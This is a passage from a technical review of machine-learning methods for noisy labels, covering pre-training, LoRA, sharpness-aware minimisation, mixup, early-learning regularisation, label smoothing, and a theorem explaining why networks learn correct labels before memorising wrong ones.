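Hendrycks and colleagues corrupted their labels at random, but Gu and colleagues repeated the comparison with their simulated raters, whose mistakes depend on the image. Gu and colleagues fine-tuned three architectures on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of cats and dogs. Networks with ImageNet pre-training were more accurate on both datasets, and their accuracy fell more slowly as the raters' error rate rose.

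ImageNet pre-training did not help on PatchCamelyon, a set of microscope scans of lymph-node tissue. Gu and colleagues suggest that these images look too different from ImageNet photographs for the learned features to be useful. Pre-training may also have had less damage to prevent. In a separate experiment, they found that label noise did less damage on PatchCamelyon than on cats and dogs, perhaps because the task is harder even with clean labels.

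Labels collected from the web can also be wrong because the image shows something that belongs to none of the classes. *Beyond Synthetic Noise* (2019) introduced the first benchmark for controlled experiments on such errors, with annotations that record whether each web label is correct. Gu and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that pre-training also improves robustness to web noise.

For images unlike those in ImageNet, Szczecina and colleagues suggest pre-training on the target images themselves. Their method uses no labels, so wrong labels cannot affect the features it learns. It also helped with human labelling errors. On the version of CIFAR-10N with about 40% wrong labels, 50 epochs of pre-training with SimCLR raised accuracy from 72.7% to 78.7%, and on CIFAR-100N, the equivalent for CIFAR-100, from 43.9% to 47.6%. On the clothing photographs of Clothing1M, just 20 epochs of this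 pre-training gave higher accuracy than starting from ImageNet weights.

The features give some idea why. Before training on the labels, Szczecina and colleagues projected the features into two dimensions. Images of the same class formed clusters after SimCLR pre-training, but not with ImageNet or random weights. A classifier that starts from such clusters has less to learn from the labels. After fine-tuning with 60% wrong labels, the SimCLR network still separated the classes better than the others. Its silhouette score, which measures how compact and distinct the clusters are (1 is best), was 0.27, against 0.13 with ImageNet weights and 0.08 from scratch.

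The method needs plenty of images. When a network was trained to outline the objects in pictures using only about 1,500 training images, ImageNet weights did much better than pre-training on the target images alone, and combining the two worked best.

### Freezing the pre-trained weights

The surest way to keep wrong labels from damaging the pre-trained weights is to leave those weights alone. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, passed every CIFAR image through a frozen network and trained only a linear classifier on the resulting features. They used ordinary logistic regression, made no allowance for label noise, and chose its settings by cross-validation on the noisy labels. (Their justification comes from a theory of how much information noisy labels carry about the clean ones, which they call relative signal strength.)

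A simple classifier on frozen features from DINOv2, a large self-supervised image model, reached 99.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with clean labels and 99.0% with 60% symmetric noise. Accuracy was still 95.5% at 80% noise but fell to chance at 90%, where the correct label is no more common than any other. A linear classifier on raw pixels lost only four points between clean labels and 60% noise, but it started at 41%. A simple classifier on frozen features thus resists noise in either case, and the quality of the features determines its accuracy.

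The approach also did well on human labelling errors. Its accuracy was 98.7% on the CIFAR-10N labels chosen by majority vote and 83.2% on CIFAR-100N, where the best earlier method in the comparison reached 73.8%. It fell short only on the worst version of CIFAR-10N, where it reached 95.7% and ProMix, a method designed for noisy labels, reached 96.3%. DINOv2 had learned from a far larger collection of images than CIFAR, so these margins may come more from its features than from the way the classifier handles noise.

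Freezing gives less protection when label errors depend on the image. When Zhu and colleagues simulated such errors on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 98.2% at 30% noise, 93.4% at 40% and 74.7% at 50%. With 50% symmetric noise, it was 99.1%. If similar images tend to receive the same wrong label, even a simple classifier can learn the mistake as a pattern.

After fitting the linear classifier, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network on the same labels. The table compares accuracy before and after fine-tuning, for clean labels and for the CIFAR-10N label set in which 40% of labels are wrong.

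| Pre-trained network | Clean, frozen | Clean, fine-tuned | 40% wrong, frozen | 40% wrong, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 90.2% | 95.9% | 85.3% | 71.9% |
| ResNet-50, self-supervised on CIFAR | 92.5% | 94.1% | 87.9% | 65.0% |
| DINOv2, small version | 96.1% | 98.2% | 91.1% | 67.4% |

Fine-tuning improved all three networks on clean labels but lowered their accuracy by 13 to 24 points on noisy ones. The frozen and fine-tuned networks started from identical features, so good features alone cannot explain the robustness, which also depends on how far training moves the weights. The fine-tuned DINOv2 network scored below the 72.7% that Szczecina and colleagues got on the same noisy labels with a small network that had no pre-training, although the two experiments differ in other ways.

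These results are compatible with those of Hendrycks and colleagues, who also fine-tuned every weight, but briefly and in very small steps. Whether to fine-tune depends on how noisy the labels are. With the majority-vote labels, about 9% of which are wrong, fine-tuning still raised the accuracy of the ImageNet network from 89.2% to 92.0%, but lowered that of the other two networks.

### Language models fine-tuned on noisy labels

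Almost everyone who builds a text classifier now starts from a pre-trained language model. Label-noise experiments on text classifiers therefore rarely include a model trained from scratch, so they can measure how robust pre-trained models are to noise but not how much of that robustness is due to pre-training.

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) tested GPT-2 (124 million weights), Qwen2 (half a billion) and Llama-2 (seven billion). One task was to classify 10,000 Yelp reviews as positive or negative after some of the training labels were flipped.

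| Model | Clean labels | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.3% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 75.5% |
| Qwen2 | 94.4% | 90.7% | 81.6% | 57.7% |
| Llama-2 | 94.1% | 91.6% | 95.1% | 85.1% |

All three models lost less than four points at 20% noise, but at 40% the losses ranged from 9 to 37 points. Noise of 40% is more severe here than on CIFAR-10, because labels become useless at 50% noise with two classes and at 90% with ten. The choice of labels to flip also affects accuracy. At 40% noise, GPT-2 scored 82.3% when labels were flipped at random, but only 75.5%, the figure in the table, when the flipped labels belonged to especially influential examples.

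A single result at this noise level is not very reliable. When the researchers trained Llama-2 on the 40% noise with three other random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples, its accuracy was 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%. The first run shows no damage, while the last is far worse than guessing.

Label noise also reduced performance on tasks where the model writes its answer. Replacing 40% of the training answers with unrelated ones lowered Qwen2's F1 score, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, from 68.0 to 49.7 on questions about a passage. Translation performance fell less in the two larger models. The early layers remained similar to those of models trained on clean labels, and the changes were concentrated in the later layers, which hold more information about the task.

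Real label errors may reduce accuracy more than simulated ones. The same paper cites Dawei Zhu, Michael Hedderich and colleagues, who found in 2022 that BERT, an earlier language model, is robust to synthetic noise but performs substantially worse when the errors depend on the text.

### Do low-rank adapters resist noise?

Many people fine-tune language models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a compromise between freezing the weights and training them all. It keeps each original weight matrix W₀ fixed and learns only an addition to it:

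W = W₀ + BA,

where B has r columns and A has r rows. The rank r is small, often between 8 and 128, so there are far fewer numbers to train. If limiting movement protects against noise, LoRA should be more robust than full fine-tuning.

In the 2026 experiments, LoRA was not more robust to label noise than full fine-tuning. On reviews with 40% flipped labels, GPT-2 reached 73.9% accuracy with LoRA and 75.5% with full fine-tuning. The paper reporting these experiments attributes the opposite claim, that adapters are generally more robust, to *Towards Robust and Generalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Noisy Label Learning* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2024). Kim, Kim and Lee fine-tuned BERT on SST-5, which sorts sentences from film reviews into five grades of sentiment, and BANKING77, which sorts bank customers' questions into 77 types. For each method, they reported the peak test accuracy and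 the average over the last few epochs.

| Data | Symmetric noise | Full, peak | Full, last epochs | LoRA, peak | LoRA, last epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-5 | 20% | 51.3% | 47.0% | 52.0% | 49.5% |
| SST-5 | 60% | 47.9% | 35.5% | 48.2% | 46.1% |
| BANKING77 | 20% | 88.8% | 83.4% | 89.2% | 88.3% |
| BANKING77 | 60% | 78.2% | 58.5% | 81.9% | 77.5% |

LoRA and full fine-tuning reach similar peak accuracies, except on BANKING77 at 60% noise. The differences are large by the end of training, when LoRA is ahead by 11 points on SST-5 and 19 on BANKING77 at the higher noise level. LoRA therefore mostly helps when training runs too long. With 40% class-dependent noise on BANKING77, full fine-tuning had the higher peak, 66.9% against 64.5%, but again fell behind LoRA by the end.

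This may explain why the GPT-2 comparison showed no advantage. Those models trained for only three epochs, which may have been too short for full fine-tuning to reduce accuracy as much as it can. A difference of 1.6 points is also weak evidence when other runs in the same paper varied widely.

LoRA's limited capacity also has a drawback. Kim and colleagues found that adapters were poor at memorising wrong labels, but also fitted the correctly labelled examples less well when noise was present. Their remedy, CleaR, uses each example's loss to estimate how likely its label is to be correct, and routes examples that are probably clean through the adapters more often. With 60% noise on BANKING77, this raised LoRA's accuracy in the last epochs from 77.5% to 83.5%.

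*Weed Out, Then Harvest* (2025) instead uses two adapters, one meant to learn from clean examples and the other from mislabelled ones. In its measurements, a language model without any protection fitted the clean examples first and the noisy ones gradually afterwards, which confirms that language models follow the same order as image networks.

In *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise*, Steele (2026) offers a theory of the adapters' robustness. An update of rank r to a matrix with d rows and k columns has r(d + k − r) degrees of freedom. Steele proves that once the number of examples exceeds this figure, the adapter cannot fit some sets of labels. A low enough rank would then force the network to fit the common pattern instead of arbitrary labels.

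This limit probably rarely applies in experiments like those above. For a 768 × 768 matrix, a typical size in the smallest GPT-2, a rank-8 adapter has 8 × (768 + 768 − 8) = 12,224 degrees of freedom. That exceeds the 10,000 reviews in the sentiment task, and a model usually has adapters on many matrices. Steele also cautions that the theorem shows only that some labellings cannot be fitted, and that for classification it is a qualitative guide.

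A second result in the same paper concerns the best rank, which balances underfitting against fitting noise. For a noise rate η (here not the step size) and n examples, it grows in proportion to

(n / (d(1 + η)))^(1/(2α + 1)),

where α describes how well a low-rank update can capture the true pattern, and typically lies between 1 and 2. The best rank therefore falls as noise rises, but only slightly. With α = 1, going from clean labels to 40% noise lowers it by about 11%, for example from 16 to 14.

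Steele's third result fits Kim and colleagues' experiments better. In a simplified model of training, the adapter learns the clean pattern first and starts to memorise wrong labels only after a time inversely proportional to the learning rate. A lower learning rate or a shorter run would then protect the network even if it had enough capacity to memorise every label.

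## Which other regularisers help, and by how much?

Early stopping and pre-training limit how long a network trains or how far its weights move. Other regularisers change the loss, the training examples or the update step so that a network can train to the end and memorise less. Their gains look largest against a network trained to the end without regularisation, because it has memorised many wrong labels. A fairer baseline is that same network at its best epoch, since early stopping already achieves that accuracy.

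### Weight decay and distance penalties

Weight decay adds a penalty on the size of the weights to the loss:

L(W) + (μ/2)‖W‖²,

where μ sets the strength. Every training step then shrinks each weight slightly, so a weight stays large only if many examples keep pushing it up. A pattern shared by thousands of images does this, while a single wrong label has much less effect.

In *Does label smoothing mitigate label noise?* (2020), Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained a linear classifier on two clusters of points in a plane. Flipping 5% of the labels in one class moved the classifier's boundary towards that class, and penalising large weights moved it back towards the best position.

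Ordinary amounts of weight decay do not have this effect in deep networks. Lukasik and colleagues trained a 32-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 20% symmetric noise, using weight decay with μ = 0.0001. After full training, it still scored only 80.4%, 13 points below Chen and colleagues' larger, early-stopped network.

Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, but training starts from other values. Hu, Li and Yu (2019), in *Simple and Effective Regularization Methods for Training on Noisily Labeled Data*, therefore penalise the distance from the starting weights θ(0):

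L(θ) + (λ²/2)‖θ − θ(0)‖².

Early stopping, like the penalty, leaves a network near its starting point, so the two methods should give similar results. On two small tasks, telling the digit 5 from 8 and airplanes from automobiles, the penalty lowered the test error to about the level of early stopping.

Hu and colleagues propose a second method, which they prove equivalent to the distance penalty in very wide networks. Each training example i gets its own adjustable number bᵢ, and training fits f(xᵢ) + λbᵢ to the label instead of f(xᵢ) alone. Because bᵢ affects only example i, it can fit the error in that example's label while the weights learn what the examples share. They discard these numbers after training.

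They tested this second method on all of CIFAR-10 with a 34-layer network. At 40% symmetric noise, ordinary training with early stopping reached 86.4%. Training with the extra numbers reached 88.6% at the best epoch and 87.8% at the last. The method therefore added about two points and made the choice of epoch much less important. This network was probably too narrow for the equivalence proof to apply, so the result does not measure the effect of the distance penalty itself.

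### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for weights whose loss stays low even after a small change. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, define its goal as

min over W of max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(W + ε).

Each training step has two parts. SAM first moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, which gives ε = ρ∇L/‖∇L‖. It then computes the gradient at that point and applies it to the original weights:

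W ← W − η∇L(W + ε).

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) takes two gradient computations per step instead of one. Foret and colleagues expected it to resist label noise because wrong labels also disturb the training loss.

They trained a 32-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, separately with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), SAM and mixup, which trains on blends of images. The last column of the table gives Chen and colleagues' results with early stopping.

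| Symmetric noise | SGD | Mixup | SAM | Early stopping (Chen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 84.8% | 93.0% | 95.1% | 93.6% |
| 40% | 68.8% | 90.0% | 93.4% | 90.1% |
| 60% | 48.2% | 83.8% | 90.5% | 82.5% |
| 80% | 26.2% | 70.2% | 77.9% | – |

At 40% label noise, SAM beat SGD by 25 points but the early-stopped network by only 3. Its lead over the early-stopped network grew to 8 points at 60% noise, although the early-stopped network was larger. The two sets of experiments also differ in other ways, so these gaps are rough.

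For SAM too, Foret and colleagues chose ρ on a validation set with clean labels, and the choice mattered a great deal. In a variant that trains a second network on the first one's predictions, validation error at 40% noise was 6.0% with ρ = 0.1, but 25.6% with ρ = 0.05, their usual default, and 31.2% without SAM. At 80% noise, ρ = 0.05 was far better than ρ = 0.1. Under symmetric noise, differences this large would probably have shown up on a noisy validation set too.

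### Why sharpness-aware minimisation helps

Baek, Kolter and Raghunathan (2024) point out in *Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?* that the usual account of SAM, in which it ends training in a flat region of the loss, cannot explain its success with noisy labels, because accuracy peaks long before the loss settles. They studied what SAM does earlier in training, using a version that computes a separate ε for each example.

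The gradient from one example is the product of two terms. The error term measures how far the prediction is from the label, and the Jacobian measures how the network's output responds to each weight. In a linear model the Jacobian is the input x, so SAM can change only the error term. With two classes, SAM changes the error term from σ(−z) to σ(−z + C), where z is the model's score in favour of the given label, σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) and C = ρ‖x‖.

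With C = 1, SAM raises the error term from 0.047 to 0.119, a factor of 2.5, for an example that the model already fits well (z = 3). For one that it fits badly (z = −3), the term rises by only 3%, from 0.953 to 0.982. Since training fits the correct labels first, SAM lets them influence the weights for longer.

In deep networks, however, this reweighting mattered little. Baek and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 30% symmetric noise and applied SAM to one term at a time. The table shows the best test accuracy of any epoch.

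| Training | Best test accuracy |
|---|---|
| SGD | 52.5% |
| SAM on the error term only | 54.1% |
| SAM on the Jacobian only | 69.2% |
| Full SAM | 69.5% |
| SGD with penalties on the last layer | 60.8% |

Nearly all of SAM's gain came from its change to the Jacobian, although Andriushchenko and Flammarion had earlier attributed it to the error term. For a two-layer linear network, Baek and colleagues prove that this change acts roughly like a penalty on the last layer's weights and on the activations that feed into them. Adding such penalties to SGD recovered about half of SAM's gain. The networks already used ordinary weight decay, so penalising the last layer specifically gave a further benefit.

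Their explanation is that these penalties keep the network's outputs small. The loss on correctly labelled images then never quite reaches zero, so those images continue to affect the weights, and the loss on mislabelled images cannot grow as large. *Understanding SAM's Robustness to Noisy Labels through Gradient Down-weighting* (2024) extends the analysis to individual components of the gradient, and argues that SAM slows memorisation by weakening some of them.

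The accuracies in this experiment are low for CIFAR-10, probably partly because it used no data augmentation (random crops or flips of the training images). SAM led SGD by 8 points even on clean labels, so only about half of its 17-point lead looks like robustness to noise. The last-layer penalties added one point on clean labels, so nearly all of their benefit was specific to noise.

### Dropout and mixup

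At each training step, dropout sets each hidden unit's output to 0 with probability q and otherwise divides it by 1 − q. The network therefore cannot rely on a few particular units to store the label of one image. Arpit and colleagues found that well-tuned dropout made it harder for networks to fit random labels and did not harm accuracy on real data.

Dropout alone does not prevent the damage, though, since the networks Hendrycks and colleagues trained from scratch used it and still made many errors. Neither experiment isolates how much accuracy dropout adds at a given noise rate.

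Mixup, which Hongyi Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2017, blends random pairs of training examples and their labels:

x̃ = ℓxᵢ + (1 − ℓ)xⱼ,  ỹ = ℓyᵢ + (1 − ℓ)yⱼ,

where ℓ is a random share between 0 and 1. Suppose that a cat with the label "truck" makes up 70% of a blend and a ship the other 30%. The label is then 70% "truck" and 30% "ship". The next time the cat appears, its partner and share will be different. To memorise the wrong label, the network would have to recognise the cat in all these blends.

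In Foret and colleagues' experiment, mixup raised accuracy at 40% noise from 68.8% to 90.0%, almost the same as Chen and colleagues achieved with early stopping. Foret and colleagues tried four mixup strengths and reported the best score at each noise level, which slightly favours mixup.

Peak accuracies suggest that mixup also improves on early stopping alone. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu, Razavian and colleagues, 2020) reproduces earlier results for an 18-layer network, including the best test accuracy of any epoch. With 50% symmetric noise, mixup raised this peak from 79.4% to 87.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 46.7% to 57.3% on CIFAR-100. However, the baseline was rather weak, since Chen and colleagues reached 82.5% on CIFAR-10 without mixup, even at 60% noise.

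### Early-learning regularisation

Liu and colleagues' own method uses a network's early predictions to restrain its later ones. For each training image, it keeps a running average tᵢ of the network's predicted probabilities pᵢ:

tᵢ ← βtᵢ + (1 − β)pᵢ.

Early-learning regularisation (ELR) then adds a term to the cross-entropy loss:

L + (λ/n) Σᵢ log(1 − pᵢ·tᵢ).

The dot product pᵢ·tᵢ is large when the current prediction agrees confidently with the earlier ones, which lowers the loss.

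In an invented example with three classes, a picture of a cat is labelled "truck", and the network's current and average past probabilities are both 0.8 for "cat" and 0.1 each for "truck" and "ship". Cross-entropy alone pushes the "cat" score down with strength 0.8 and the "truck" score up with strength 0.9. With λ = 3, which Liu and colleagues used for symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, ELR instead pushes "cat" up with strength 0.19 and reduces the upward push on "truck" to 0.41. If the label had been correct, ELR would have increased the upward push on "cat" from 0.2 to 1.19. ELR thus weakens the influence of wrong labels and strengthens that of correct ones, as long as the early predictions are right.

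The exact form of the term matters. When Liu and colleagues tried a more obvious penalty that pulls each prediction towards its running average, the network fitted its early guesses, right or wrong, and eventually memorised the wrong labels. Averaging also matters, since accuracy with 60% symmetric noise dropped to 38% when they used only the latest prediction.

With a 34-layer network on CIFAR-10, ELR raised accuracy from 81.9% to 89.2% when 40% of the labels were redrawn at random, which left about 36% of them wrong. Hu and colleagues reached 86.4% with early stopping, using the same architecture and slightly more wrong labels, so at most three of ELR's seven points look like a gain over early stopping. Under 40% class-dependent noise, ELR raised accuracy from 80.1% to 90.1%, only one point above Chen and colleagues' early-stopped network.

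The result is very different on CIFAR-100 with 40% class-dependent noise, where ELR reached 73.3% and Chen and colleagues' early-stopped network reached 54.5%. But on CIFAR-100, Liu and colleagues also used the running averages to update the training labels, so part of this gain may come from correcting labels rather than regularisation.

Liu and colleagues tuned the method on a tenth of the training images but did not say whether those images had clean labels. The omission may not matter much, because accuracy changed little across reasonable settings.

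### Label smoothing

Label smoothing takes a little probability from the labelled class and spreads it over all the classes. If y is the label written as zeros and a one, the new target is

(1 − α)y + α/K.

With ten classes and α = 0.1, the target is 0.91 for the labelled class and 0.01 for each of the others.

Lukasik and colleagues note that label smoothing appears to make label noise worse. On average, smoothing with α = 0.1 has the same effect on the targets as redrawing a tenth of the labels at random. If 20% of the labels are already wrong, the average target for the true class falls from 0.80 to 0.73.

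Smoothing is also the reverse of backward correction, which uses the transition matrix to undo the effect of noise on the loss. For symmetric noise, backward correction subtracts a share of the loss for every class, whereas smoothing adds a share. With ten classes, the exact correction corresponds to α = −0.29 in the formula above at 20% noise and α = −0.8 at 40%.

Even so, smoothing raised accuracy. Lukasik and colleagues trained a 32-layer network on labels with 20% symmetric noise and used α = 0.1 for each method. For the two corrections, α is the assumed noise rate. The table shows accuracy at the end of training.

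| Data | No correction | Label smoothing | Forward Correction | Backward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 80.4% | 84.0% | 80.8% | 77.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.1% | 60.7% | 61.3% | 53.9% |

The comparison puts the corrections at a disadvantage because α = 0.1 corresponds to only about half the actual noise. Both corrections improved with larger values of α, and Forward Correction generally gave the best results. On ImageNet, the best smoothing setting raised accuracy from 70.9% to 71.6%, and the best Forward Correction setting raised it to 73.4%. Lukasik and colleagues compared settings by test accuracy, so the best scores are slightly optimistic.

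Smoothing can add noise to the targets and still help because label noise causes two problems. It changes the probabilities that the network would learn from unlimited data, and it gives the network wrong labels to memorise when data are limited. Smoothing makes the first problem slightly worse without changing which class has the highest probability. In the example with 20% noise, the true class still has an average target of 0.73, compared with 0.03 for each other class.

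Smoothing reduces the second problem. Redrawing a label at random gives an image one wrong class to memorise, whereas smoothing spreads the same probability evenly and adds nothing specific to any image. Smoothing also limits how far confidence can lower the loss. With α = 0.1, the loss on an image is lowest when the labelled class is 91 times as probable as any other, whereas without smoothing more confidence always lowers it. For a linear model with squared loss and centred data, Lukasik and colleagues show that smoothing multiplies the weights by 1 − α, which shrinks them much as weight decay does.

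The predictions on mislabelled training images fit this explanation. With α raised from 0 to 0.2 on CIFAR-100, the network repeated the wrong label on 8.3% of these images, down from 17.9%, and predicted the true class on 53.0%, up from 39.9%.

Loss correction deals with the first problem but leaves much of the second. Toner and Storkey, in *Label Noise: Correcting the Forward-Correction*, give an example with two clearly separated classes and 40% symmetric noise. A model that predicted the true probabilities would have an average loss of 0.673 on the noisy labels. Forward Correction allows the training loss to fall to 0.511, which a network can reach only by memorising the noisy labels. This helps explain why smoothing can compete with loss correction, which has the better theoretical justification.

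### How much smoothing is best?

Researchers still disagree about the best amount of smoothing. Jiaheng Wei and colleagues reported in 2022 that smoothing loses its advantage at high noise rates, where the best amount can be zero or negative. Negative smoothing sets the target for the labelled class above 1 and the others below 0, which rewards confident predictions. The exact correction for symmetric noise is a form of negative smoothing, and the amount becomes more negative as the noise rate rises.

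By contrast, Lu, Xu and He (2023), in *Rethinking Label Refurbishment*, found that smoothing worked best with α at 0.8 or 0.9 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 under symmetric noise. With ten classes, α = 0.9 gives the labelled class a target of only 0.19 and each of the others 0.09. Lu and colleagues observed that such heavy smoothing kept the weights close to their starting values, much as the distance penalty does. But most of the negative values of α they tried also beat training without smoothing.

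These findings are compatible if positive smoothing limits memorisation and negative smoothing corrects the targets. The better choice would then depend on the noise rate, the network and the length of training. Someone with only noisy labels could try several positive and negative values and compare the resulting accuracy on a noisy validation set, which works well under symmetric noise. Positive smoothing also lowers the network's confidence in its predictions, while negative smoothing raises it.

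### How current methods combine regularisers

Most specialised methods for noisy labels now combine regularisation with other techniques. An early example is ELR+, in which Liu and colleagues combined ELR with mixup, a running average of the weights and a second network. How much each part helped depended on the noise. Adding mixup to a single ELR network raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.2 points with 40% symmetric noise and by 8.9 points with 80%.

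Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026) introduce Jo-SNC in *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency*. The method checks whether a label is clean by comparing it with the network's prediction and by examining the most similar images. To find images that belong to none of the classes, it looks for large differences between the predictions for two altered versions of the same image. It trains normally on the labels it considers clean and uses other training rules for the rest. A regulariser encourages consistent predictions across altered versions of an image and across similar images. Sun and colleagues criticise ELR and similar methods for learning too little from the data.

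With good features, a simple classifier can handle human labelling errors nearly as well as complicated methods do. On the worst version of CIFAR-10N, ProMix only narrowly beat Zhu and colleagues' simple classifier on frozen features.

### Which gains add to early stopping and pre-training?

The distance penalty and early stopping gave similar results on the two small tasks, which suggests that the penalty mostly repeats the gain from early stopping. Light label smoothing appears to recover only part of that gain. With α = 0.1 and 20% noise, it reached 84.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the end of training, while Hu and colleagues reached 89.7% by early stopping with a network of similar depth. The penalty and label smoothing may still be useful when there is no reliable way to choose a stopping epoch.

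The evidence for a gain beyond early stopping is strongest for SAM. It raised peak accuracy by 17 points in Baek and colleagues' experiment, and about half of that gain looks specific to label noise. Hu and colleagues' extra numbers also raised peak accuracy, but only by about two points. Mixup and ELR add little to early stopping on CIFAR-10 at moderate noise rates, though mixup seems to add more when most labels are wrong.

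Fewer of these experiments start from a pre-trained network. The clearest gain comes from ELR on Clothing1M, where an estimated 38.5% of the labels are wrong. Using settings chosen for CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues raised the accuracy of a network pre-trained on ImageNet from 69.1% to 72.9%. Chen and colleagues gained only one point on the same data by choosing a better epoch, so most of ELR's benefit is probably in addition to that of pre-training and early stopping.

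Regularisers can help less when the pre-trained features are already very strong. At 60% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues' classifier on frozen DINOv2 features was more than eight points ahead of a network trained from scratch with SAM. Regularisers can therefore help more when no pre-trained model suits the images, or when the whole network has to be trained on the noisy labels.

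## Why do networks learn the correct labels first?

Correct labels on similar pictures move the weights in the same direction, while wrong labels move them in scattered directions. Li and colleagues based a proof on this idea.

### Ten nearly identical images

Suppose a network trains on ten nearly identical pictures of a cat. Annotators labelled eight correctly as "cat" (+1) and two wrongly as "dog" (−1). The sign of the network's output decides the class. Training minimises the square loss, which is half the sum of the squared differences between outputs and labels.

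Because the pictures are so alike, almost any change to the weights that raises the output for one raises it for all ten. If all ten must share one output, the best choice is the mean label, (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. That is positive, so the network classifies all ten pictures correctly, including the two with wrong labels. To fit the wrong labels as well, it would have to move those two outputs to −1 and the other eight to +1, which it can do only by using the tiny differences between the pictures.

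Gradient descent exploits such differences slowly. For each picture, take the list of derivatives of the output with respect to every weight. The dot product of two such lists gives the effect that a training step on one picture has on the output for the other. Suppose this is 1 for a picture with itself and 0.99 for any two different pictures, and that it stays constant during training. The 10 × 10 matrix of dot products then has only two distinct eigenvalues:

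- 1 + 9 × 0.99 = 9.91, for the pattern in which all ten outputs move together;
- 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, for any pattern in which the ten changes add up to zero.

Each step multiplies the remaining error along a pattern by 1 minus η times its eigenvalue. With a step size of η = 0.1, these factors are 0.009 and 0.999. A single step therefore removes 99% of the shared error but only 0.1% of the rest. If all outputs start at zero, then after τ steps they are

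0.6(1 − 0.009^τ) + 0.4(1 − 0.999^τ) for the correctly labelled pictures, and

0.6(1 − 0.009^τ) − 1.6(1 − 0.999^τ) for the mislabelled ones.

| Step | Output, correct label | Output, wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| 470 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.85 | −0.41 |
| 5,000 | 1.00 | −0.99 |

The network gets all ten pictures right after one step and keeps them right until about step 470, which leaves plenty of time to stop training. If the pictures were less alike, with a dot product of 0.9, the network would start predicting the wrong labels after about 47 steps. This may partly explain why Li and colleagues saw a weaker effect on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. Adding pictures widens the gap between the two speeds. With 100 pictures and the original dot product, the larger eigenvalue would be about 99 and the smaller one would still be 0.01.

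The same pattern appears in linear models. In *Generalization Guarantees for Neural Networks via Harnessing the Low-rank Structure*, Oymak, Fabian and colleagues (2019) simulated a linear model with 200 examples and 500 input features. The true labels depended on only five directions in the input, and both inputs and labels contained random noise. Test error fell quickly over the first few steps, then slowly rose again.

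### The theorem

Li and colleagues prove that a simple neural network behaves the same way on clustered data. Their data set has n inputs, each a vector of length 1 with d entries. The inputs form M clusters of roughly equal size, and each input lies within a distance ε₀ of its cluster's centre. All inputs in a cluster belong to the same class, but a class may have several clusters. Each class's label is a number between −1 and 1, and the labels of any two classes are at least δ apart. At most a fraction ρ of the labels in each cluster are wrong (this ρ is unrelated to the ρ of sharpness-aware minimisation).

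The network has one hidden layer of k units:

f(W, x) = vᵀφ(Wx).

Training adjusts only the weights W, which start as random draws from a normal distribution. The output weights v stay fixed, half of them at 1/√k and half at −1/√k. The activation function φ is smooth, with bounded slope and curvature. Gradient descent minimises the square loss and uses all the examples at every step.

Two more quantities describe the clusters. C is the matrix whose rows are the M centres, and ‖C‖ is its largest singular value. The number λ(C) measures how well the network can tell the centres apart. It is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix of similarities between the centres, and it is zero if two of them coincide. Leaving out logarithmic factors, and with c₁ to c₄ as constants that depend only on φ and on how evenly the clusters are filled, the theorem requires

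k ≥ c₁M²‖C‖⁴/λ(C)⁴,  ε₀ ≤ c₂δλ(C)²/M²,  ρ ≤ δ/8.

With a step size of η = c₃M/(n‖C‖²), training then runs for

T = c₄‖C‖²/λ(C)

steps. At that point, with high probability over the random starting weights, the network's output is closer to the true class's label than to any other, for every input within ε₀ of a cluster centre. This covers the mislabelled training examples as well as new inputs from the same clusters.

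Neither the required width nor the stopping time depends on the number of examples. If λ(C) is roughly constant, the required width grows at a rate between M² and M⁴, and the number of steps grows at most in proportion to M. Within each cluster, the label errors can follow any pattern, even one chosen by an adversary, as long as their share stays below the limit.

### How the proof works

The proof rests on the Jacobian, written here as a matrix J with one row for each training example and one column for each weight. If r is the list of differences between the outputs and the training labels, a small gradient step changes it approximately to

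r ← (I − ηJJᵀ)r.

In the ten-picture example, JJᵀ was the matrix of dot products. Its eigenvalues are the squares of J's singular values, so each step multiplies the error along a pattern with singular value σ by 1 − ησ².

Li and colleagues start with the case ε₀ = 0, in which all inputs in a cluster are identical. Identical inputs have identical rows in J, so J has n rows but a rank of at most M. Training therefore changes every output in a cluster by the same amount. The true labels are also the same across each cluster, so the gap between the outputs and the true labels lies entirely in directions in which training can change the outputs.

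The label errors mostly lie outside those directions, because a few wrong labels are not a pattern shared by the whole cluster. Only the average error in each cluster lies along them. Two labels differ by at most 2, and at most a fraction ρ of a cluster's labels are wrong, so the errors move the cluster's mean label by at most 2ρ. In the ten-picture example, ρ is 0.2 and the mean moved from 1 to 0.6, which is exactly 2ρ.

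Training then shrinks the reachable part of the error at a steady rate. Once this part is also below 2ρ, every output is within 4ρ of its true label. Picking the nearest label gives the right class if the output is off by less than δ/2, half the gap between labels. Setting 4ρ equal to δ/2 gives the limit ρ = δ/8.

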